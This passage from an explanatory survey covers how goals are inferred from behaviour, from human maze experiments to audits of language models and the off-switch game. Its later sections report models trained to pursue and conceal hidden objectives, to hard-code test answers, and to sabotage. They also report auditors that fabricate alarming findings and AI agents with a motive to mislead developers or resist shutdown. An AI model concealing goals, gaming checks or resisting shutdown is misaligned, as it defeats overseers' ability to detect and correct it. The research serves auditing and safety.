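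The boat example shows why it matters where the clips end. If one clip ends in the rough water and another in the harbour, the owner will almost always choose the first, whether they like rough water or merely put up with it, so the choice is almost no evidence of which is true. With the two clips that end at the fishing ground, each choice is as informative as a step in the corridor example, and three choices of the same clip are enough to raise the observer's confidence from 50% to 95%. A small amount of data can therefore distinguish a means from an end, if the observer has a short list of candidates and chooses the comparisons well.

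Marklund and Van Roy point out that clips show outcomes, so people can indicate whether their goal has been met. An action shows only what someone chose given their beliefs, so inferring goals from actions alone may require stronger assumptions.

Watching what a person does when the means no longer leads to the end can help show which of the two they value. A chess player who can either capture the queen or give checkmate will give checkmate if only winning matters to them. A boat owner who cares only about the catch will stop going out in rough water if the fish disappear. But this works only if the owner knows the fish are gone, and an owner who keeps going from habit will look like one who enjoys the trip.

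A means can also serve several ends. If Alice still chooses vegetables over an equally healthy ice cream, she may like vegetables, or they may be cheaper. The observer has ruled out health as her only reason, but would have to make the prices equal to test whether price matters. Even then, she might have another reason the observer hasn't thought of.

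## Experiments on people and programs inferring goals

If the observed agent is a program, experimenters can build it with a known goal and check guesses against that goal. Studies of human observers mostly compare people's guesses with the predictions of a mathematical model, which helps explain how people infer goals but doesn't show whether their guesses are right.

### People watching dots in a maze

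Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed people short animations of a dot moving through a maze. In the first experiment, they told 16 participants that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places. The maze had a wall in the middle, sometimes with a gap in it. The 99 animations stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second experiment, 16 participants saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants watched up to four trips to a single goal and predicted the alien's route from a new starting point.

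The researchers compared these judgements with four models. All four use the same Bayesian calculation as the corridor example, with Boltzmann-rational agents and a small penalty for every step, but they allow different kinds of goals. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with participants' average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the model assumes about the alien | Goal partway along the path | Goal in hindsight | Route from a new start |
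|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may have one stop to make on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only its latest move reveals its goal | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The crude rule in the bottom row does almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because most of the paths made the goal fairly obvious. The animations with a gap in the wall are more informative. In some of them, the alien went around the wall, although the gap offered a shorter way to B, and then made a move that suited A and B equally. Participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the crude rule rated them about the same. People were therefore using the whole path, including the shortcut the alien had passed up.

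No single model fits all three experiments. A model that lets goals change can explain a detour as a change of goal, but it gives no reason to expect the same detour next time. People did expect it, especially if the detour was long and the alien had passed through the same square from several starting points. Baker and colleagues compare this to someone who sometimes goes a few blocks out of their way when walking home from work. If that person passes the same spot on the way home from the doctor's, they probably mean to go there. The spot could be an instrumental goal, such as a shop that sells groceries, or somewhere they simply like to be. The experiment did not test whether people can tell which.

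### Inferring beliefs and desires together

The aliens could see the whole maze, so the models did not need to account for an alien being wrong about it. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) removed this simplification in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In one of their animations, a student leaves his office to find lunch. He sees a Korean food truck but walks past it and around a building until he can see a Lebanese truck in a second parking spot, then turns back and eats at the Korean truck. Viewers concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although none appears in the animation.

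In the first experiment, 16 participants rated how much the student liked each kind of food and what he had initially believed about the far parking spot. The researchers' main model looks for combinations of beliefs and desires that would make the student's path sensible, given what he could see at each step. In the second experiment, 176 participants recruited online knew which food carts an agent preferred and had to work out the carts' unseen positions from the agent's path. The table again shows correlations with people's average judgements.

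| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The agent already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs the agent nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from movement, with no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second row shows that a model that leaves out false beliefs is also worse at predicting judgements about desires. If the student had known all along that the Lebanese truck was behind the building, it would make no sense for him to walk there and back. The model based on movement cues predicted judgements about beliefs as well as the main model did, but was much worse at the other two tasks. It also needed ten fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second.

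These results mostly concern agents who behave sensibly. Baker and colleagues excluded five of the first experiment's 78 scenarios from the analysis because the agent's path did not fit their definition of rational behaviour. In those cases, an observer would have had to consider that the agent had made a mistake. Baker and colleagues also warn that people may assume others are rational in situations where those others do not plan well. A close match between the model and human judgement could then mean that both are making the same error.

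### Simulated agents with known biases

Inferences about real people are hard to check because nobody has an independent record of their reward functions. Asking them does not solve the problem, since the biases that affect their actions may also affect their answers. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people. They produced eight kinds of irrationality by changing one part at a time of the equation that a perfect planner uses to calculate value. For example, a short-sighted person counts only the next few rewards, and an optimist overestimates the chance of outcomes they would like. A person with an illusion of control overestimates the chance that an action will have its most likely effect, so an 80% chance of success might seem like 94%.

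The observer watched each simulated person take up to 30 steps in a random world with ten states and tried to identify their reward function from a list of 64. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by its *log loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. An observer who learns nothing and gives each candidate a probability of 1/64 has a log loss of about 4.2. An observer who gives the right answer a probability of 50% in half of all cases but only 0.01% in the other half does worse, with an average log loss of about 5.0, because confident mistakes raise log loss sharply.

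According to Chan and colleagues, an observer who assumes that a systematically biased person is Boltzmann-rational can do worse than one who ignores the evidence. An observer who assumes the right kind of bias but the wrong strength can still do better than one who assumes Boltzmann rationality.

A biased person's goals can be easier to infer than a rational person's if the observer has the right model of the bias. For seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at least one strength of the bias led to better inferences than perfect rationality did, given enough steps. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a driver is behind other cars. A driver who plans far ahead makes the same manoeuvre whether they prefer high speeds or low ones. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right, while one who prefers to go slowly merges and stays in the lane. This is consistent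 with the theoretical result that optimal agents reveal the least about their goals. However, the comparison used the most informative strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference harder. The observer also knew exactly which bias the person had, which nobody knows with real people.

Some people plan well but have false beliefs about what their actions will do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) treats these beliefs as something to infer from behaviour, along with goals. For example, a player landing a spacecraft in a video game may think the brakes are twice as strong as they are, and brake too late. An observer who assumes the player understands the brakes might conclude that the player wants to crash. If the observer had already seen the player brake too late in other games where the player was clearly trying to land, the observer could infer the false belief and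 correct for it.

### Learning the biases from data

Both approaches require the observer to have some idea of what kind of mistake to look for. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to remove this requirement. They describe a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month before the deadline, and misses it anyway. An observer who assumes that people overvalue immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine that drew this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

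Shah and colleagues simulated several kinds of biased agent on a grid with good and bad squares, where a move sometimes sent the agent sideways. One kind set off for a large reward but gave in to a smaller one on the way. Another foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. The researchers trained a neural network to plan as the agents did, producing a policy from a map and a reward function. They could then infer an agent's unknown goal by adjusting the reward function until the network's policy matched the agent's behaviour.

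A program cannot infer an agent's goals from its behaviour without further assumptions, because an agent that maximises a reward function behaves exactly like one that minimises its opposite. Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks, and tried two ways of ruling out the minimising explanation. In one, they first trained the program on tasks where they gave it the agent's reward function. In the other, they gave it no reward functions but assumed that the agent was close to optimal.

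Learning how an agent plans could work better than assuming the wrong thing about it. But the neural network planned less accurately than a standard exact algorithm, and this outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, even when the program knew some of the reward functions. Shah and colleagues concluded that for the foreseeable future, programs would need to combine learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases. Part of the difficulty came from the planning networks available in 2019, so better ones could change the result.

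### One policy for each goal

A program that only has to choose among a few known goals can avoid modelling the planner. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a person who leaves home for either the grocery shop to the northeast or work to the southeast. Two routes to the shop are equally quick, but the person always takes the one that starts north, through a park. If they set off east, an observer who knows only the map will think both destinations are equally likely. An observer who knows the person's habits will guess they are going to work.

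GRAIL learns such habits by imitation. It trains a separate policy for each possible goal, using examples of the agent pursuing that goal. Given the beginning of a new path, it compares each step with what each policy would have done and picks the goal whose policy comes closest. This doesn't require information about why the person likes the park or whether walking through it is a mistake.

Elhadad and colleagues tested this on a small grid with two goals and an agent that preferred one of several equally short routes to each. They measured success by the F1 score, which reaches 1 when the program identifies every goal correctly. Given 20–40% of the path, GRAIL scored 1, while GRAQL, an earlier method that assumes near-optimal behaviour, scored between 0.3 and 0.5. The test was easy for a program with a model of the agent's habits, because the agent usually set off north towards one goal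 and east towards the other.

The gains were smaller in another test, where the agent was inefficient in the same way whatever its goal. It made unnecessary turns before each action but otherwise followed its usual path. With six possible goals and 30% of the path visible, the best version of GRAIL scored 0.84 and GRAQL 0.57. When the agent took the shortest path without extra turns, GRAQL, which assumes that the agent is optimal, did slightly better with two or four goals, but not with six goals and 30% of the path visible.

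GRAIL needs someone to label the example paths with the agent's goal, and it learned from only a handful of paths per goal on the grid. The tests also never changed the environment. If builders closed the park, the policy for the grocery shop would not necessarily predict the person's new route, whereas a model of what the person likes about the park might. Russell preferred inferring rewards to copying policies because of this same weakness.

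### Desires, beliefs and a partial path

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a neural network to infer simulated pedestrians' preferences and beliefs as well as their destinations. The pedestrians walked to 24 places in six categories, such as places to eat. Each pedestrian had stable preferences and might wrongly believe that up to five places were closed. The network's input was ten of a pedestrian's past walks, five recent ones and part of the current one. It estimated the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then used these estimates and the current path to predict the destination.

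With half of the current path visible, the network's first guess was right 36% of the time, both for familiar pedestrians and for new ones. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time, and always guessing the pedestrian's most visited place was right 12% of the time for familiar pedestrians. A Bayesian model that was given rough information about how pedestrians move did about as well as the network, at 35%. With the whole path visible, the Bayesian model was right 93% of the time and the network 56%. Doering and colleagues explain that only one destination fits a nearly shortest path once all of it is visible, and that the network cannot do as well as the Bayesian model here without information about how pedestrians move.

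The network was much worse at inferring beliefs. It correctly classified 76% of the places as believed open or closed, but most places were believed open, so this accuracy is weak evidence that it could infer beliefs. Its F1 score for the places that pedestrians believed were closed was only 0.33. One reason is that five recent walks can cover at most five destinations. A pedestrian who has not visited a café recently may think it is closed, or may have gone elsewhere. Removing the part of the network that estimated beliefs changed the accuracy of its predicted destinations by less than one percentage point.

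Doering and colleagues also edited the network's estimates of pedestrians' preferences and beliefs. Replacing a pedestrian's estimated preferences with a liking for another category raised the predicted probability of going to that category by 14 to 34 percentage points on average. Changing the pedestrian's estimated belief about their actual destination to "closed" lowered the predicted probability of going there by only about two percentage points. It should have fallen to zero, because pedestrians in the simulation never go to a place they believe is closed. The network had learned to use preferences roughly correctly but had learned little about how beliefs affect behaviour.

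### Why these successes do not contradict the impossibility theorems

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to observers who have only behaviour to learn from, but the observers in all these experiments also had assumptions or extra data. Chan and colleagues told the observer which bias to assume. Shah and colleagues supplied either known reward functions or the assumption that the agent was nearly optimal, and GRAIL started with paths labelled by goal. Doering and colleagues trained their network on the pedestrians' true beliefs and preferences, and they explicitly do not claim that behaviour alone would have been enough.

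Human observers supply many of the assumptions themselves. In the maze experiments, the researchers told participants that the aliens had goals, but not that they would prefer shorter routes. People seem to expect this from an early age. Baker and colleagues describe studies in which infants six to twelve months old expected a moving shape to take an efficient route to its goal, even when the obstacles changed. The theorem implies that the alien's path alone could not have justified such expectations, but people who hold them can still agree about the alien's goal and be right about it.

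The experiments also considered few explanations of behaviour. The maze had three marked places, the random worlds had 64 possible reward functions, and GRAIL chose among at most six goals. None included the indifferent planner, which would make the same moves whatever it wanted. A high score therefore shows that an observer can distinguish the explanations it was given, but it is not evidence against those the researchers left out. The researchers could calculate what an agent with each goal would do because the worlds were small. It is much harder to calculate what a person with a given goal would do when choosing a career.

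Labels like those GRAIL uses are easier to get for some human goals than for others. An experimenter can ask people to walk to a shop, then record their routes. Those records will help predict which route they take next time, but perhaps not how they handle money, because people probably have different biases in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. For the goals that matter most to people, the experimenter usually has no independent way to find the right label.

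Finally, none of the observed agents had any reason to mislead the observer. An AI system might have one if its developers would retrain it if they discovered a goal they disliked. In the corridor example, three steps to the left raised the probability that the agent wanted A from 50% to 95%. If one agent in ten hid its goal by walking exactly as if it wanted the other one, the same three steps would raise the probability to only 86%, and further steps could never raise it above 90%.

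## Experiments on inferring the goals of trained AI systems

People who study a trained AI system can run it in situations they choose, record its internal activations as it runs and, if they built it, search its training data. In most experiments so far, the researchers also chose the system's training target. But that target is not necessarily the system's goal, and some of these experiments reveal much more about the target than about the goal.

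### Recovering a reward from a language model

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They first used reinforcement learning to make the models' text less toxic, with rewards from a toxicity classifier. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. For each prompt, they paired a toxic output from the original model with a non-toxic one from the retrained model, and looked for a reward function that scored the non-toxic output much higher.

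The reward function recovered from the smaller model correctly classified 84% of 500 test sentences, and the one from the larger model 89%. Half the sentences were toxic, so guessing would get 50%. Training on the recovered functions also reduced toxic output about as much as training on the original reward. On a standard set of prompts, the smaller model's measured probability of toxic output was 12.4% before reinforcement learning, 6.7% after training on the original reward and 6.2% after training on the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%.

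This is weak evidence that anyone could find a system's terminal goal this way. The pairs already contrasted toxic text with non-toxic text, so the method had little chance of finding anything else. An observer who did not suspect toxicity would not have known which outputs to pair. The test also compared the recovered functions with human labels, not with the reward used to train the models. Both functions matched the labels slightly better than the original reward did, so a high score does not show that they copied that reward faithfully.

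Many different reward functions also passed the test. For the smaller model, Joselowitz and colleagues show eight that classified sentences about equally well, although some gave large rewards to harmless text and others gave large penalties to toxic text. They consider this variety a strength, because a developer can choose the function that suits the task. But it doesn't help an observer determine which function the model has, if it has any of them. The experiment also didn't require distinguishing means from ends, because toxicity is a property of the text itself.

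### Goals that fit the training equally well

An agent trained to reach a red cross in a series of mazes might end up pursuing red crosses, anything red, any cross, or whatever object the maze contains. All four goals earn full reward in training, so watching the agent in more mazes of the same kind would not show which one it had learned. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new environment.

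In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in such mazes. Twelve learned to reach a single object, with one of three colours and one of four shapes. The other 96 learned to reach one object and then a second, which in some cases was the same as the first. The researchers then placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested every agent a hundred times on each of 276 pairs, some of which included colours and shapes that had never appeared in training.

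Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed Boltzmann-rational choices between objects. Scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest. This consistency was surprising because the agents had only ever had one object to go to during training. Shape usually mattered more than colour, a known tendency of the type of neural network used, so an agent trained on a red cross was more likely to have learned to pursue crosses than red things.

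Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training raises the value of the goal object until it reaches a fixed level, and divides the increase between the object's two features. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers, in which the fixed level is 4 and both features always get an equal share:

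| Feature | Trained on a red cross | Then trained on a black cross | Trained only on a black cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cross | 2 | 3 | 2 |

When the second stage begins, the black cross is already worth 2 because of its shape, so training adds only 2 more. "Black" ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage, and "cross" gains value. "Red" keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. The agent then values the red cross at 5 and the black cross at 4. If it met both, it would choose the red one about 73% of the time, even though the second stage rewarded only the black one.

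Brown and Young's full model lets some features gain value faster than others, and lets training on one feature change the value of another. It uses the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents in an extended set, some of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. Leaving out the first stage made the predictions worse, but ignoring the order of the stages hardly changed them. An observer who knows a system's training history can therefore form a useful prior about its goals before seeing it in a new situation.

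These results come from one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. Developers train large language models in several stages too, but nobody has shown that the same arithmetic applies to them. Means and ends were also unusually easy to tell apart in these experiments, because each episode ended when the agent reached an object, so the object could not be a means to anything later.

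### A language model that picks up useless keys

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied means and ends in a language model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. The researchers then made the key useless.

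| Grid | Runs in which the model picked up the key | Runs in which it reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Removing the door is like taking away the fish to see whether a boat owner still goes out in rough water. The model mostly stopped collecting the key, so the key was mostly an instrumental goal. However, when the model strayed from the shortest route in the grid with no door, 75% of the wrong steps were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions did not fully suppress this. The model would behave the same way if it valued keys slightly for their own sake or sometimes acted as if there were a door. The key may also have made the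 model less likely to reach the goal, because the model reached it in 75.5% of runs in grids identical to those in the last row but with no key.

Arghal and colleagues give two reasons for looking inside the model as well as at its behaviour. An agent that fails to reach a goal may have the goal but lack the ability, and a system with a bad goal may behave well as long as doing so is useful to it. They also cite Bellot and colleagues' result that an agent's observed behaviour only loosely constrains predictions of what it will do in new situations.

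The first reason applied to the grid. The model took a best step 97% of the time on grids of 7 by 7 squares, but only 79% of the time on grids of 15 by 15. To find out why, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict something about the model's situation from its *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing an output. Their better probe identified the contents of a square about 70% of the time, and its estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, was right 39% of the time on grids where the better one was right 76% of the time.

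They then worked out the best moves on the map that the probe had decoded. On average, about 58% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The figure may overstate this, because even an unrelated map would make some wrong steps look right, especially on an open grid where two of the four directions are often equally good. The model's steps also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one, so the probe was probably missing information that the model used.

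The activations also contained some information about the model's planned moves. Just before the model moved, probes predicted its next step correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using activations recorded before the model began to reason, they predicted its next five steps correctly 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. But the model's instructions specified the goal square, so these experiments show how well the model pursues a goal that someone has just given it and reveal little about what it would pursue without instructions.

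### Information the model has but does not use

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how closely the same model's moves follow from its beliefs and values in a 9-by-9 grid with a key and a locked door. They used probes to estimate what the model believed about its position, the key and the door, and fitted the Boltzmann formula to its moves to estimate how much it valued each state.

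The fitted values predicted only 29% of held-out moves when the researchers made the model answer at once, and 45% when they let it reason first. Guessing randomly among the four directions would predict 25%. The same method recovered much more when fitted to the moves of a perfect planner, so the low scores were not only due to a weak method. The fitted numbers are values rather than rewards, so researchers cannot tell from them whether the model's goal was to get the key itself or to open the door.

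Okcu and colleagues define the *belief-action gap* as the value that a move is expected to lose compared with the best available move, given the estimated beliefs and values:

R = max_a E[ g(next state after a) ] − E[ g(next state after the chosen move) ]

Here g is the fitted value of a state, and E averages over the states the model might believe it is in. The gap fell from 0.47 to 0.27 when the model reasoned first. But the probes located the model less precisely after reasoning, so a more accurate representation of its position does not explain why its moves improved. In three cases, the model chose to walk into a wall but, when the researchers asked, correctly answered that the wall blocked its way. An observer who assumed that the model always acted on the information it had would have to conclude that its goal was to stay where it was.

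They also tried to change the model's decisions. Partway through its reasoning, they inserted a sentence stating that its second choice was the correct move. The model switched every time if it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases if that probability was above 95%. Changing the activations had much less effect. The researchers could read from them how decided the model was, but adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random pattern. Replacing the activations for the last twelve tokens (words or fragments of words) of the reasoning with those from another decision worked better, but produced the other decision's move only about 21% of the time.

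Arghal and colleagues similarly found that changing activations in one layer at a time did not change the model's moves. A probe can therefore find information about a goal even when that information does not control what the system does, at least not where the probe found it. Okcu and colleagues point out that other edits might still work.

### Whether these systems have goals at all

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) argue that it makes sense to attribute goals to language models, which some researchers doubt. They asked models to choose between pairs of possible outcomes and found that a utility function fitted the choices of larger models more closely. Like the orderly choices of Brown and Young's maze agents, this result shows that a single scale describes the choices well. However, a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match how it acts.

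Everitt and colleagues (2025) try to separate having a goal from being good at achieving it. According to Arghal and colleagues, the method measures how goal-directed a model is relative to its abilities on the task. An agent that cannot read a map will often go the wrong way even if it has a destination. Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness differed measurably from performance and carried over from one task to another.

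Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that such behavioural methods fail when goals are coarse or underspecified, when the agent is uncertain, and when several agents interact. The useless key is a simple example, because much of what the model did fits both "reach the goal square" and "reach the goal square, and pick up a key if that takes no extra effort". If a model's supposed goal were to be helpful, far more behaviour would fit, and it would be hard to say what could count as evidence against that goal.

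Much of this disagreement depends on what a goal is. MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing goals is a way of predicting behaviour. For them, an agent is goal-directed to the extent that assuming a utility function helps predict what it does. By that standard, the maze agents clearly have goals, while the case for GPT-OSS-20B in Okcu and colleagues' grid is much weaker. If a goal is instead an internal state that causes behaviour, researchers have to find that state and show that changing it changes what the system does. Okcu and colleagues found suggestive states in their grid experiments but could not reliably control behaviour through them.

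Someone deciding whether to deploy a system can leave part of this question open. They need to know what the system will do in situations its developers did not test, and describing it in terms of goals is useful if that predicts its behaviour better than a list of habits would.

### Auditing a model with a planted objective

Researchers can test whether people would notice a bad goal by training a model to have one. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it.

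Marks and colleagues gave a language model the objective of exploiting flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They had the model read invented documents describing 52 such flaws, for example that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it further, rewarding it for exploiting most of these flaws. The model ended up with dozens of odd habits that all served the same objective, so to succeed, an auditor had to identify that objective rather than only list the habits.

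*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The teams' methods included questioning the model, examining its activations and analysing its training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed. That makes the result less encouraging, because the data contained documents describing the flaws the model was exploiting. Developers who accidentally gave a model a bad goal might find nothing so explicit in its training data.

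A replication on a different model gives some reason to call the planted objective a goal. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rewarded the model for exploiting all but five of the flaws. The model had only read about those five, but it exploited them anyway. A model trained instead to imitate high-scoring answers generalised less well.

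The researchers then trained the model to hide its objective, after which automated questioning almost never revealed it. Two less direct methods also failed. One had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the other had it complete a text about an assistant behaving strangely. In the original game, these methods had exposed relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

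Looking inside the model was more promising. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, added needless decimal places or recommended a film, and also when it read the documents about reward models. But the feature was also active for chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers did not run a game to test whether an auditor would have understood it.

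### Behaviour or internal access

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built AI agents to play it instead. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective of Marks and colleagues' model in 13% of attempts. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its activations, and the last two were both key to winning. Single agents tended to fixate on early guesses. When many worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. But Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game, so the figures may be too favourable.

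AuditBench compares tools on a larger scale. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted behaviours in 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. There were 14 behaviours, including flattering users and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

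| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a change to the activations intended to make the model honest | 22.3% |

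The three most successful tools use only the model's outputs, though an ordinary chatbot user could not apply all of them. Tools that read or changed activations helped the agent with some models and hindered it with others. For example, the "honest" models often reported faults they did not have, which gave the agent false leads.

The agent often seems to have had the evidence but failed to interpret it. One model wrote programs that cheated on tests by hard-coding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. With a model sceptical of AI regulation, the same tool raised the agent's successes from one to eight in 16 attempts. An observer choosing among three goals in a corridor doesn't have this difficulty, because the options given include the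 right answer.

The method researchers used to plant the behaviour mattered at least as much as the auditing tools. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on example conversations. For models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against admitting anything, the average success rate was 22%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

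Newer tools have changed how studying a model's behaviour compares with having access to its internals. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on trained to make a model state the behaviours it has learned, and reports that it beat all earlier tools on AuditBench. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate activations into ordinary text. One copy of a model explains an activation in writing, a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that explanation, and training rewards accurate reconstructions.

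Anthropic tested these explanations in a game with a similar hidden motive but no access to the training data. An auditor that used them won between 12% and 15% of the time. Without them it won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining activations. Internal access therefore helped when the auditor could not search for the documents that had planted the motive. However, some explanations mention details that appear nowhere in the text the model was reading, and an error about the model's motives would be harder to spot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that activation oracles, similar tools that answer questions about activations in plain language, have given auditing agents no clear advantage.

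### False alarms and missed goals

An auditor also has to recognise when a model is harmless. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor at Anthropic five models, two of them harmless and three that they had trained to sabotage the company's work but not to conceal it. The auditor saw only the models' behaviour, in about 2,100 transcripts produced by an automated agent, and classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summary and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them.

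Rewarding auditors for finding problems can produce false alarms. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded an AI auditor for conversations that looked concerning or for naming a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings and to state conclusions it had not established. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including models with no planted behaviour. The small model they trained then matched a much larger one.

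Even an auditor that never raises a false alarm can leave a lot of doubt when it finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the auditor finds such objectives 42% of the time, the rate for Anthropic's combined agents. If it finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 6%. This calculation also assumes that an objective that arose by accident is as easy to find as a planted one. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow training changes only a small and readable part of what goes on inside a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours help with natural ones.

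## Does uncertainty about human goals make an agent accept shutdown?

Audits can miss a bad objective, so developers also need to be able to switch a system off when it misbehaves. But a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop them, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a remedy that relies on goal inference. Its robot wants only what is good for a particular person but is unsure what that is. If she reaches for the switch, this is evidence that the robot's plan is bad for her, so the robot has a reason to let her press it.

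The off-switch game is a small *assistance game*, a game in which a human and an AI share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. Researchers also call assistance games cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The AI is the observer, and the human is the observed agent.

### Why the robot waits

Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a box of old papers in its owner's hall. Throwing them out is worth 2 to her if they are rubbish and −6 if she still needs them. The robot thinks they are rubbish with probability 0.8, and it has three moves. It can act at once and prevent her from stopping it. It can announce its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The table gives the value of each move to the owner, which is also the robot's payoff.

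| The robot's move | Papers are rubbish (probability 0.8) | She needs them (probability 0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 2 | −6 | 0.4 |
| Waits for an owner who always chooses correctly | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is the best move here, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it is never worse than the others if the owner is perfectly rational. Let U be the value of the action to her. She allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting always gives the larger of U and 0. On average, therefore,

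E[ max(U, 0) ] ≥ max( E[U], 0 )

The right side is the best the robot can do without asking. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Even if the robot were 99.9% sure the papers were rubbish, waiting would still be better by 0.006. This is a case of a theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

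The proof requires the robot to believe that the owner's choice depends on U. If it believed she had a 20% chance of switching it off regardless of U, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and acting at once would be better. Soares and colleagues (2015) had earlier added a shutdown rule to a fixed utility function. At best, this made the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

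The robot can be uncertain about facts as well as values. It may know exactly how its owner feels about clutter and important documents, but not know that the deeds to her house are in the box. She may know this, so the robot still has a reason to wait.

### An owner who makes mistakes

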